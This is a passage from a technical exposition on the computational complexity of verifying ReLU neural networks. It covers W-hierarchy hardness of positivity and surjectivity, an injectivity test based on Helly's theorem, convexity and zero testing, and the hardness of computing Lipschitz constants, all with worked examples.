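This reduction takes polynomial time even when k is as large as n, so positivity is NP-hard for d = 1. Positivity is therefore para-NP-hard with respect to d when depth is unlimited.

When d = 1 and the depth ℓ is the parameter, the reduction produces a network with k + t + 1 layers. Since t is a constant, this number is bounded by a function of k, as a parameterized reduction requires. Positivity with one input is therefore W[t]-hard with respect to ℓ for every t. The certificate that records two choices per hidden layer shows that this problem is also in W[P]. When d is the parameter and ℓ is fixed, by contrast, the formula can't have more levels than the network has hidden layers.

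Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm decides positivity for networks with one input in ρ(ℓ) · N^o(ℓ) time, for any function ρ. The same holds for every other fixed input dimension d, since a network can ignore additional inputs. Region enumeration takes n^(ℓ−1) · poly(N) steps for one input, so its exponent is optimal up to a constant factor. The hard instances need very precise inputs. For example, with n = 1000 and k = 20, the single input has 60 decimal digits.

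### Networks with four neurons per layer

The layers that read the digits become wider as n grows, because each step takes two neurons. But deep networks can be hard to verify even with few neurons per layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks with a single input between 0 and 1, where the problem is to decide whether some input makes the output satisfy a linear condition, such as being exactly 0. This problem is NP-complete at width 4 and solvable in polynomial time at width 1. Its complexity at widths 2 and 3 is open.

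The reduction starts from 3-SAT and writes an assignment as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, which can read the first digit by rising gradually in the gap between these intervals. Binary leaves no gap, because numbers that start with 0 fill the interval up to 1/2 and those that start with 1 begin at 1/2, so the function would have to jump there.

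The network checks one clause at a time and uses the same few neurons throughout. After reading a digit, it moves that digit to the end of the number. For example, the assignment (true, false) is stored as 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Reading the first digit turns this into 13/16, whose digits are 3 and 1, and reading the second restores 7/16 for the next clause. A second stored number records which clauses have failed. Three neurons per layer are enough for inputs that are valid encodings.

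Other inputs could produce false solutions, so Bournez and colleagues add a filter. In its idealized form, the filter is a function with jumps. If x starts with a 1 or a 3, the function removes that digit, and otherwise it returns 1. Applied twice to 7/16, it gives 3/4 and then 0. Applied to 0.6, it gives 1 and stays there. After n rounds, the result is 0 exactly for the valid encodings of n variables. The network replaces the jumps with steep slopes, which lets through some other numbers close to encodings that end too early. Another component replaces their missing digits with valid ones. The slopes have to be very steep because later layers can magnify small errors exponentially. A fourth neuron carries the filter's result to the end.

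The reduction shows that fixing both d and the width doesn't make verification tractable when depth is unlimited. It doesn't give W[t]-hardness with respect to ℓ, because the depth of the networks it constructs grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

### A joint bound for depth and input dimension

The exponent must grow in proportion to d when ℓ is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. An algorithm that takes N^(ℓ+d) steps would satisfy both conditions. For a network with 10 inputs and 11 layers, its exponent would be 21, compared with 100 for region enumeration.

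Froese and colleagues rule this out by spreading the k digits over several inputs. With d inputs, each encodes at most ⌈k/d⌉ labels (k/d rounded up). The network reads the digits of all inputs in parallel, so it needs only ⌈k/d⌉ + t + 1 layers. The table shows the possibilities for k = 100 and t = 2.

| Inputs d | Layers ℓ | ℓ + d | (ℓ − 1)d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 104 | 102 |
| 4 | 28 | 32 | 108 |
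| 10 | 13 | 23 | 120 |
| 25 | 7 | 32 | 150 |
| 100 | 4 | 104 | 300 |

An algorithm with this exponent would be unsurprising at either end of the table, where ℓ + d is about as large as k. At d = 10, the square root of k, it would find 100 variables with an exponent of only 23. In general, choosing d near √k makes ℓ + d about 2√k, which grows more slowly than k, so the algorithm would solve the formula problem in ρ(k) · n^o(k) time for some function ρ. This would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

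The same choice of d also rules out running times larger than N^(ℓ+d). On these networks (ℓ + d)² is about 4k, so any exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)² also grows more slowly than k. Under the hypothesis, therefore, no algorithm decides positivity in ρ(ℓ, d) · N^o((ℓ+d)²) time for any computable function ρ. This excludes an exponent of (ℓ + d)^1.99, for example. Region enumeration has the exponent (ℓ − 1)d, apart from a constant, which is at most (ℓ + d)²/4. An exponent that grows quadratically in ℓ + d is therefore sufficient and, under the hypothesis, necessary.

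### Surjectivity with one and two inputs

In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues introduced the problem of deciding whether a network is surjective, meaning that its output takes every real value, and identified it as the complement of a basic verification task. Like positivity, surjectivity of ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d, so current evidence suggests that the two problems are equally hard for a fixed number of layers. But they differ when there is only one input and depth is unlimited.

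Region enumeration decides whether a network f is surjective by removing all biases and checking whether the resulting function f₀ takes both positive and negative values. This works because the biases change the output by at most a constant, however large the input. If f₀ is positive at a point v, then f₀ grows without limit along the ray through v, and so does f. If f₀ is also negative somewhere, f takes arbitrarily large negative values too and, being continuous, every value in between. If f₀ is never positive, f can't exceed the constant, and if f₀ is never negative, f is bounded from below, so in either case f isn't surjective.

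With one input, there are only two rays, so it is enough to evaluate f₀ at 1 and −1. The network is surjective exactly when one of the two outputs is positive and the other negative. In the three-neuron network with five regions, removing the biases leaves

max(0, 4 · max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x)),

which is 4 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, so the network isn't surjective. This test takes polynomial time at any depth. The hardness proof for positivity doesn't apply because all the digit-reading steps depend on biases. Without them, each step becomes max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x), which is always 0.

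Adding a second input makes surjectivity hard again. Homogenization turns the one-input network into a bias-free network h with a second input y, and h still performs all the digit-reading steps at y = 1. Before homogenizing, Froese and colleagues change the first hidden layer so that its steps and its copy of x return to 0 when x is far above n^k. This prevents homogenization from creating new positive outputs. As in the clique reduction, h is negative at (0, 1), so it is surjective exactly when it is positive somewhere. Surjectivity with two inputs is therefore NP-hard and W[t]-hard with respect to ℓ for every t. The Exponential Time Hypothesis also rules out N^o(ℓ) time, as it does for positivity.

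### Does each layer correspond to one level?

The reductions turn each additional level of a formula into one additional layer. Whether the correspondence also holds in the other direction is an open question. Froese and colleagues ask whether ℓ-layer positivity is W[ℓ − 1]-complete with respect to d, meaning that it belongs to W[ℓ − 1] as well as being W[ℓ − 1]-hard.

Even the case ℓ = 2 is unresolved, because it is not known exactly where positivity with one hidden layer lies in the W-hierarchy. A proof that this problem is W[2]-hard would make the answer no, unless W[1] = W[2].

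If the answer is yes for every ℓ, there is a limit on how efficiently a program can rewrite deep networks as shallower ones. Suppose a program could turn every 4-layer network into a 3-layer network that computes the same function, in FPT time with respect to d. We could then decide positivity for a 4-layer network by rewriting it and solving the 3-layer problem. But the 4-layer problem is W[3]-hard, and a yes answer would place the 3-layer problem in W[2], so no such program could exist unless W[3] = W[2].

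An equivalent 3-layer network might still exist in some of these cases, but it could be too large to write down or take too long to find. The argument would also exclude programs that change the function, as long as they preserve whether it is positive anywhere and bound the new input dimension by a function of d.

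## Properties that are easy for one hidden layer and hard for two

Positivity is W[1]-hard with respect to d even for networks with one hidden layer. Some other properties are easier to decide for one hidden layer and become W[1]-hard with respect to d only when the network has more layers. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer outputs 0 everywhere, or whether it computes a convex function, takes polynomial time. Deciding whether the hidden layer is injective is coNP-complete but FPT with respect to d.

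### When a layer is injective

A layer is injective if no two different inputs give the same vector of outputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives two main reasons to want injectivity. A generative model turns a short code into, say, an image, and recovering the code from the image only makes sense if a single code produces it. In inverse problems, where a network models how an unknown object produces measurements, injectivity means that the measurements determine the object. Injectivity can also be a privacy risk, since someone who sees the network's outputs may be able to infer a private input.

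A neuron that is on outputs w·x + b, which gives one linear equation for x, while a neuron that is off outputs 0, which only shows that w·x + b is at most 0. To determine x, the neurons that are on must supply d independent equations. Puthawala and colleagues proved that a layer without biases is injective if and only if, in every cell, the weight vectors of the neurons that are on have rank d.

One implication is simple. If the weight vectors in some cell have rank below d, some direction u is perpendicular to all of them. A short step along u from a point inside the cell then changes no output.

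For the other direction, suppose two different inputs x and y give the same outputs, and consider their midpoint. A neuron that is on at x has the same value at y, so its weight vector is perpendicular to x − y. A neuron that is off at both has an argument of at most 0 at the midpoint. The argument is 0 there only if it is 0 at both x and y, in which case the weight vector is also perpendicular to x − y. So in any cell that touches the midpoint, all neurons that are on have weight vectors perpendicular to x − y, and these vectors have rank below d.

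Bruna and co-workers had published a similar condition earlier. According to *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024), it isn't equivalent to injectivity, but it becomes so if neurons exactly at their switching point count as on. Puthawala and colleagues wrongly claimed that one can replace the weights of every neuron with a negative bias by zeros and then ignore all biases. In the 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues gave a counterexample with one input and the two neurons max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x). This layer is injective, but the claimed rule would leave only max(0, −x), which is 0 for every positive x. Froese and colleagues also proved that the rank criterion holds with any biases.

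The criterion implies that an injective layer has at least 2d neurons. Without biases, the neurons that are on at a typical point x are off at −x, and at least d neurons must be on at each point. Biases don't change this, because they are negligible far from the origin. An injective layer that takes a 784-pixel image as input therefore needs at least 1,568 neurons.

2d neurons are rarely enough for injectivity, though. Puthawala and colleagues showed that a bias-free layer of this size is injective only if it consists of d linearly independent weight vectors and a negative multiple of each. For independent Gaussian weights, they proved that as d grows, the probability of injectivity tends to 1 if there are at least 10.5 neurons per input and to 0 if there are at most 3.3. Between these ratios, deciding injectivity requires checking the cells, and they left open whether this can take less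 than exponential time.

### Why no polynomial test is likely

Froese and colleagues answered the question in 2024 by proving that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete. Their reduction starts from Acyclic 2-Disconnection, the problem of deciding whether a directed graph can be split into at least two pieces by removing a set of arrows that contains no directed cycle.

The layer has one input for each node except the last, whose value is fixed at 0. An arrow from i to j becomes the neuron max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ), which outputs xᵢ − xⱼ when it is on. If the arrows whose neurons are on connect all the nodes, we can start from the fixed 0 and calculate every other value. Otherwise, some piece isn't connected to the last node, and we can shift all its values by the same small amount without changing any output.

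The arrows whose neurons are off point from a smaller value to a larger one, so they can't form a cycle. Conversely, for any set of arrows without a cycle, we can choose values that increase along all of them. The layer is therefore not injective exactly when the graph problem has a solution.

The three-node graph with arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 gives a layer that is not injective. With x₃ = 0, its neurons are max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₁). At (−2, −1), only the third neuron is active, and the output is (0, 0, 2). Changing x₂ to any other value between −2 and 0 gives the same output. Removing the arrows for the two inactive neurons isolates node 2. If we add arrows from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, the nodes stay connected for every input, and the layer is injective.

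The result also holds for any larger number of layers, because the extra layers can pass the values on unchanged. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in 2^o(n+d) time whether a layer with n neurons is injective.

### A search with at most d levels

Checking every cell takes on the order of n^d steps. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues searches for a cell of rank below d without listing every cell. It keeps a set S of neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, and the region R of inputs where every neuron in S is on. At the start, S is empty and R is the whole input space.

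1. If S contains d neurons, stop this branch. Every cell in R has rank d.
2. Set aside all neurons whose weight vectors lie in the span of those in S. They can't raise the rank, so it doesn't matter whether they are on.
3. Use linear programming to look for a point of R where all remaining neurons are off. If there is one, the rank there is below d, so the layer isn't injective and the search ends.
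4. Otherwise, at least one remaining neuron is on at every point of R. Find at most d + 1 of them for which this is still true.
5. For each of these neurons, add it to S and repeat the procedure.

Step 4 uses Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly published in 1923. It states that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. Here, each convex set is the part of R where one of the remaining neurons is off. When step 3 fails, these sets have no common point, so there are at most d + 1 neurons that are never all off at the same point of R. The half-spaces where these neurons are on therefore cover R.

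The theorem only states that such neurons exist. To find them, the algorithm uses linear programming duality. If the inequalities in step 3 have no solution, some weighted sum of at most d + 1 of them is a contradiction, such as 0 < 0, and a linear program can find this sum in polynomial time.

The search can't miss a cell of low rank. Let x be a point inside such a cell. In each round of step 4, at least one of the chosen neurons is on at x, so at least one branch still contains x. After fewer than d rounds, S spans the weight vectors of all neurons that are on at x, and step 3 succeeds.

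Each round adds a vector outside the span of the previous ones, so the rank of S rises by one. The search tree has at most d levels, and each node has at most d + 1 branches, so there are at most (d + 1)^d leaves. The running time is (d + 1)^d · poly(N). For d = 10, the tree has at most about 2.6 × 10^10 leaves for any number of neurons, while n^d is 10^30 for a layer with 1000 neurons.

The algorithm's exponent exceeds the lower bound by at most a logarithmic factor, because (d + 1)^d equals 2^(d · log₂(d + 1)) and the number of neurons in the hard instances from the graph problem is only a constant multiple of d. Froese and colleagues ask whether the logarithmic factor is necessary.

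### A layer with five neurons

A bias-free layer with two inputs is small enough to search by hand. Let its neurons be

A = max(0, x₁), B = max(0, x₂), C = max(0, x₂ − x₁), D = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), E = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂).

At the start, no point has all five neurons off. If A and B are off, both inputs are negative, so D is on. The half-planes of A, B and D therefore cover the plane, and the search has three branches. No two weight vectors are parallel, so step 2 sets aside only the neuron already in S.

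| Neuron in S | Region R | Neurons that cover R |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≥ 0 | B, E |
| B | x₂ ≥ 0 | A, C |
| D | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | C, E |

In the first row, for example, if B is off, then x₂ is negative, so x₁ is larger than 2x₂ and E is on. Each row leads to two more branches, where S contains two independent vectors and step 1 applies. All six leaves have rank 2, so the layer is injective. The five lines divide the plane into ten cells, and the search didn't have to visit them individually.

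If we remove C, the first row doesn't change, but in the second row step 3 finds the point (−1, 2). Only B is on at this point, so the output is (0, 2, 0, 0). The input (−1.5, 2) gives the same output. The layer still has 2d = 4 neurons, but their weight vectors don't form two opposite pairs.

### Why the search doesn't work for positivity

The same method does not work for finding a positive cell. Injectivity depends only on the span of the active weight vectors, so once d neurons with linearly independent weight vectors are on, the others are irrelevant, even if hundreds of them are undecided. But any neuron that switches on or off can change whether the output is positive, even if its weight vector lies in the span of the others.

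The spike from the clique reduction shows this with a single input. Once the first of its three neurons is on, the rank is 1, the largest possible, so a search for injectivity would stop. But the output is positive only until the third neuron switches on. In a network with many labels, the half-line where the first neuron is on also contains the spikes for all larger labels.

A search for positivity could still branch on the neurons one at a time, but it might have to decide all n of them. The output can rise and fall many times as neurons switch on, whereas the rank can only grow and can't exceed d. Since positivity is W[1]-hard, probably no other quantity limits the search in a similar way.

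### Injectivity with two hidden layers

If every layer of a deep network is injective, so is the network, and the algorithm can test each layer separately. If the first layer fails the test, the network isn't injective. If a later layer fails, the network may still be injective, because that layer only receives the outputs of the previous one. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes max(0, z) in each coordinate, which isn't injective over all real inputs but leaves nonnegative inputs unchanged.

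In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues proved that the general problem is much harder. Let f be any network with one hidden layer and one output. They add an input t and construct a network that maps (x, t) to (x, h(x, t)), where

h(x, t) = t − 2 · max(0, t) + 2 · max(0, t − f(x)).

The first hidden layer computes the neurons of f and passes on x and t. The second contains the neuron max(0, t − f(x)). Since x is part of the output, two inputs with the same output must have the same x, so whether h is injective depends only on how it changes with t for fixed x.

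If f(x) is positive, h rises with slope 1 until t = 0, falls with slope −1 until t = f(x), and then rises again. It takes the same value at t = −f(x) and t = f(x), so the network isn't injective. If f(x) is 0 or negative, the last term switches on before or at the same time as the second, so the slope is never below 1 and different values of t give different values of h. The network therefore fails to be injective exactly when f is positive somewhere.

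The six-vertex clique network with output bias −5 has the value 1 at (1, 4, 13), the point that represents the triangle, and −1 at (2, 8, 13).

| t | h at (1, 4, 13) | h at (2, 8, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the middle column, t = −1 and t = 1 give the same value, so the inputs (1, 4, 13, −1) and (1, 4, 13, 1) have the same output.

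The construction adds only one input, so non-injectivity with two hidden layers is W[1]-hard with respect to d. Froese and colleagues obtain W[ℓ]-hardness for ℓ + 2 layers by starting from deeper networks f. The Exponential Time Hypothesis again rules out algorithms that run in N^o(d) time. For a fixed number of layers, this lower bound matches the running time of the obvious method up to a constant factor in the exponent. That method solves linear programs for every pair of linear regions.

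This proof needs the linear output layer. The second hidden layer passes on x and t, so its outputs still determine the input, and information is lost only when the output layer adds the three terms of h. The (d + 1)^d algorithm tests a hidden layer on its own, so it doesn't cover output layers that can merge different hidden values, although the 2026 paper describes it as an algorithm for 2-layer networks.

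With such an output layer, the clique construction makes even one hidden layer hard. Let f be the six-vertex network without its output bias, and map (x, t) to x together with

44t − f(x₁ + t, x₂ + t, x₃ + t).

Each of the six spike and stripe functions in f changes only where it is positive, with slope at most 8 in t. If the graph has no triangle, at most five are positive at once, so f rises with slope at most 40 and the expression always increases. With the triangle, all six rise together just before t = 0 at x = (1, 4, 13), and the expression falls from −5.5 at t = −1/8 to −6 at t = 0. It increases when |t| is large, so it takes some values more than once. The same construction works for any number of colors, with 44 replaced by 8T − 4, where T is the number of spike and stripe functions. The tractable case is therefore a single ReLU layer whose outputs are all available separately.

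### Checking the bends one hyperplane at a time

For ordinary networks with a linear output layer, testing whether the function is zero and testing whether it is convex are both easy with one hidden layer and hard with two. With one hidden layer, the function can bend only along the hyperplanes where neurons switch on or off, and the bend is the same along the whole hyperplane, so the convexity test that Froese and colleagues describe checks each hyperplane once.

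Several neurons may share a hyperplane. Their weights and biases are then multiples c₁, c₂, … of a common pair (w, b), and some of the multiples may be negative. Let v₁, v₂, … be the output weights of these neurons. When x crosses the hyperplane from the side where w·x + b is negative to the other side, the gradient of the network changes by w times

v₁|c₁| + v₂|c₂| + …

The absolute values appear because a neuron with a negative multiple switches off at the crossing, and losing its negative slope has the same effect as gaining a positive one.

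The function bends upwards at this hyperplane if the sum is positive and downwards if it is negative. The function is convex exactly when no sum is negative. This condition is sufficient because the slope along any straight line through the input space changes only where the line crosses a hyperplane, and a function is convex if its slope never decreases along any line.

For example,

3 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, 2x₂ − 2x₁)

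has one hyperplane, with multiples 1 and −2. The sum is 3 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 1, so the function is convex despite the negative output weight. Input-convex networks, which have only nonnegative weights after the first layer, always pass the test.

We can use the same sums to check whether the network computes the zero function. If any sum is nonzero, the function bends at the corresponding hyperplane, so it isn't zero everywhere. If all the sums are zero, the network computes a single affine function, and we check whether its coefficients are 0. This check is necessary because a function with no bend can still be nonzero. For example, max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) equals x₁.

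Both tests take polynomial time for any number of inputs and neurons. They also make it easy to check whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, for example before and after someone removes neurons to save memory. The difference of the two networks is also a network with one hidden layer, and it is the zero function exactly when the two networks agree on every input.

### One added neuron

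A single neuron in a second hidden layer is enough to defeat these tests. Let g be the clique network with its output bias, so that its maximum is 1 if the graph has a multicolored clique and at most 0 otherwise. The network

max(0, g(x))

computes the zero function exactly when there is no clique. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers computes a nonzero function is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d. Adding the neuron to deeper positivity networks gives W[ℓ]-hardness for ℓ + 2 layers.

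The local check fails because bends no longer extend along whole hyperplanes. In the six-vertex example, one neuron switches on the hyperplane x₁ = 1. The new network's output bends at (1, 4, 13) but not at (1, 4, 8), where g is −2 and the new neuron outputs 0 at and near the point. The output is nonzero only in a tiny region around (1, 4, 13), so testing the hyperplane elsewhere would find no bend.

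Convexity also becomes hard to decide, because for these networks it is equivalent to the output always being 0. The output of max(0, g(x)) always lies between 0 and 1, and a convex function on the whole input space that is bounded from above must be constant. If there is a clique, the output is positive at some points and 0 at others, so the function isn't convex. If there is no clique, the output is 0 everywhere, so the function is convex.

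The hardness result also applies to target functions other than zero. Froese and colleagues point out that one can add the hard network to a network that computes another target function, provided that network has at least three layers and is easy to construct. The sum computes the target exactly when the hard network computes the zero function. So, unless FPT = W[1], checking whether two networks with two hidden layers agree everywhere is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

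The same example shows that an unnecessary layer is hard to recognize. If there is no clique, max(0, g(x)) is the zero function, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. If there is a clique, the function is nonzero somewhere but 0 outside a bounded box. No network with one hidden layer can compute such a function, because the bends would have to continue along entire hyperplanes. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has an equivalent with one is therefore also W[1]-hard with respect to d, even if the smaller network does not have to be constructed.

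## Lipschitz constants, norm maximization and convex networks

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of different inputs. Computing it exactly is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even for one hidden layer. For input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, the difficulty depends on the norm used to measure input changes.

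A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness. If the output at x is below a threshold by a margin m and the Lipschitz constant is L, the output stays below the threshold for every input at distance less than m/L from x.

The usual measures of a vector's size are the Lₚ norms, defined as (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p). The L₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values, the L₂ norm is the Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The L∞ norm is the natural choice in the two-sensor example, where each reading can be off by some amount.

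### The steepest linear region

On a linear region with gradient a, an input change h changes the output by a·h. The largest value of a·h over all h of norm 1 is the dual norm of a. The dual of the Lₚ norm is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L₁ and L∞ are dual to each other and L₂ is its own dual.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all linear regions. It can't be smaller, because in the region with the largest norm, a short step in the best direction changes the output by that norm times the length of the step. It can't be larger either. If the segment between any two inputs is divided at the region boundaries, the output changes on each piece by at most the largest dual norm times the length of the piece, and these lengths add up to the distance between the inputs. Froese and colleagues give this argument for every p > 0, with the L∞ norm replacing the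 dual norm when p < 1.

The two-sensor network has the gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both with L₁ norm 2, so its L∞-Lipschitz constant is 2. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.5 below the alarm threshold, so no alarm can occur while both errors are below 0.25. This bound is the best possible, since the output reaches the threshold of 0 at (0.75, 0.25).

The guarantee is often weaker than necessary, because the steepest region may be far from the input. The three-neuron network with five regions has slopes −2, 0, 0, 2 and 4, so its Lipschitz constant is 4. At x = 0.25 the output is 0. The constant guarantees that the output stays below 1 within a distance of 0.25, but it actually stays below 1 within a distance of 0.75.

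### An extra input for the clique network

According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the L₂-Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for one hidden layer. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis proved that for two hidden layers, even approximating the L₁ and L∞ constants within a factor that grows almost in proportion to N is NP-hard. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues extends Virmaux and Scaman's result to every p > 0, including p = ∞, and proves W[1]-hardness with respect to d.

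The proof uses the clique network f without its output bias. This network sums T = k + k(k − 1)/2 spike and stripe functions, which can all be positive at the same point only if the graph has a multicolored clique. Just below the labels of a clique, all T functions increase together. In the six-vertex example, the gradient at (1 − 1/16, 4 − 1/16, 13 − 1/16) is (16, 16, 16).

If we delete the edge between 1 and 13, the gradient at this point becomes (12, 16, 12). Its L₁ norm falls from 48 to 40, but its largest coordinate is still 16. The L₁-Lipschitz constant of f is therefore 16 with or without the triangle.

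Froese and colleagues solve this problem with an added input y that shifts all the others at once:

h(x, y) = f(x₁ + Ty, …, x_k + Ty).

A rising spike has slope 8 in one of the original inputs and therefore slope 8T in y. A rising stripe has slope 4 in two of the original inputs, which also gives slope 8T in y. If there is a clique, the T slopes add up to 8T², so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² in every norm.

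If there is no clique, at least one of the T functions is 0 on every region. Each of the others adds at most 8T + 8 to the dual norm of the gradient: 8T from y and 8 from the original inputs. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

(T − 1)(8T + 8) = 8T² − 8.

For T = 6, this gives at least 288 with a clique and at most 280 without one. The exact constants for the six-vertex graph are:

| Norm of the input change | With the triangle | After deleting the edge |
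|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 288 | 240 |
| L₂ | 289.3 | 241.1 |
| L∞ | 336 | 280 |

The new network has k + 1 inputs, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant in N^o(d) time.

We can't conclude much about approximation because the gap is so small. With k = 10 colors, T is 55, and the two bounds are 24,200 and 24,192. Even the larger gap in the table is a factor of T/(T − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. For large k, an algorithm that is always accurate to within 1% therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases, so the reduction doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of this kind.

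### Any factor is hard with two hidden layers

With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard. If g is the clique network with its output bias, max(0, g(x)) is 0 everywhere exactly when the graph has no clique, so its Lipschitz constant is positive if there is a clique and 0 otherwise. In the six-vertex example, the L₁-Lipschitz constant is 16 with the triangle and 0 without it. An estimate guaranteed to be correct within a factor of a million would also have to be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, so computing it would determine whether the graph has a clique.

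Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d for networks with two hidden layers. Replacing g with deeper positivity networks gives W[ℓ]-hardness for ℓ + 2 layers. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

Exact computation reaches the same level of the W-hierarchy with one layer fewer, so it is W[2]-hard for two hidden layers. The proof again adds an input y, but this time y limits the size of each term. In the fire-station example, let Vᵢ(x) be the sum of the spikes for the stations that could serve village i. For positive y, the network computes

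min(V₁(x), Uy) + … + min(V₆(x), Uy),

where U is larger than any slope of the functions Vᵢ. For negative y, the output is 0. At the solution x = (2, 5), all six Vᵢ are positive, so for small y the output is 6Uy and its slope is 6U. If no choice of two stations served every village, at least one term would be 0 at every point and the Lipschitz constant would be at most 5U.

### Convex networks and corners

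Every spike in the clique network needs a neuron with a negative output weight to come down again. An input-convex network can't contain such spikes, because its output is a convex function of the input. This follows because nonnegative combinations of convex functions are convex, and so is the maximum of a convex function and 0. The two-sensor network is input-convex. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, input-convex networks have been useful in optimal control, optimal transport and convex optimization.

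For these networks, a single linear program can prove a lower bound on the output. We replace each neuron's output max(0, z) with a variable that must be at least 0 and at least z, then minimize the network's output. For the two-sensor network, we minimize h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 subject to h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₂ − x₁ and the inequalities for the input region. Larger values of h₁ and h₂ can only increase the output, so the minimum is the same as if both variables equalled the true neuron outputs. The same argument works layer by layer in deeper networks.

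An upper bound is harder to prove, but over a box it is enough to evaluate the network at the corners, because a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) also use this fact in their proof in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*. When both sensor readings lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the box has four corners. The output is −0.5 at two of them and −0.1 at the other two, so there is no alarm anywhere in the box.

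Maximizing a convex network over a box in d dimensions is fixed-parameter tractable in d, because the maximum is reached at one of the box's 2^d corners. With five inputs, 32 evaluations are enough for any number of neurons. A polynomial-time algorithm for all d is unlikely, because it would also find the size of the largest cut in a graph, which is NP-hard. That size is the maximum over the unit cube of the convex network that sums |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the graph's edges.

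Both methods require the verified quantity to be convex. A classifier's robustness depends on the difference between two scores, and this difference need not be convex even if both scores are. Computing this difference in the output layer introduces negative weights, and verification is then as hard as for other networks.

### Lipschitz constants and sums of vectors

In an input-convex network with one hidden layer and all output weights scaled to 1, the gradient on each linear region is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. If the network has no biases, these sums are exactly the vertices of the zonotope generated by the weight vectors. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest dual norm of a point in the zonotope.

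Biases don't change this. They can create regions with other sets of active neurons, but the sum of any such set lies in the zonotope. Since norms are convex, no such sum has a larger norm than the corner with the largest norm. Every corner still occurs as a gradient far from the origin, where the biases are negligible. Biases can matter when some output weights are negative. For example, a network that computes a spike has slope 8 with its biases and is 0 everywhere without them.

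For a small example, take the network

f(x) = max(0, 3x₁ + 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ − 3x₂).

| Weight vectors in the sum | Gradient | L∞ norm | L₂ norm | L₁ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 6 |
| both | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| second | (1, −3) | 3 | 3.16 | 4 |

The L₁-Lipschitz constant is the largest L∞ norm of any gradient, which is 4, from the gradient (4, 0). The L₂- and L∞-Lipschitz constants are 4.24 and 6, both from the gradient (3, 3).

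Finding these maxima is also known as the Longest Vector Sum problem, in which we choose some of n given vectors so that their sum is as long as possible. For the Euclidean norm, this is equivalent to maximizing a convex quadratic function with a matrix of rank at most d over n binary variables. Listing all vertices of the zonotope solves the problem in n^(d−1) · poly(N) steps for any of these norms.

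### Unit balls with few corners

For a convex network f without biases, the Lₚ-Lipschitz constant equals the largest output over the Lₚ unit ball, the set of inputs with Lₚ norm at most 1. The constant is the largest dual norm of any gradient z of f, and the dual norm of z is the maximum of u·z over all u in the ball. The output f(u) is the maximum of u·z over all gradients z. Both the constant and the largest output are therefore the maximum of u·z over all u in the ball and all gradients z.

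Since f is convex, it attains its maximum over the ball at a corner, if the ball has corners. The L₁ ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, the points with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and all others 0. In the example, f is 4 at (1, 0), 3 at (0, 1), 0 at (−1, 0) and 3 at (0, −1), so the L₁-Lipschitz constant is 4, as in the table. The L∞ ball is a cube with 2^d corners, the points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. In the example, the largest value of f at the four corners is f(1, 1) = 6, so the L∞-Lipschitz constant is 6.

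Computing the L₁-Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time, and computing the L∞-Lipschitz constant takes 2^d times polynomial time. Baburin and Pyatkin proved the corresponding results for zonotopes in 2007. Froese and colleagues extended them to convex networks of any depth, including maxout networks, where each neuron outputs the larger of two affine functions.

In a deeper network, the convex hull of the gradients is the projection of a polytope described by polynomially many inequalities, though it is no longer a zonotope. For each corner u of the unit ball, Froese and colleagues solve a linear program over this polytope to find the largest value of u·z among points z in the convex hull. This value is also the output of the bias-free network at u. The method takes 2d linear programs for the L₁ constant and 2^d for the L∞ constant.

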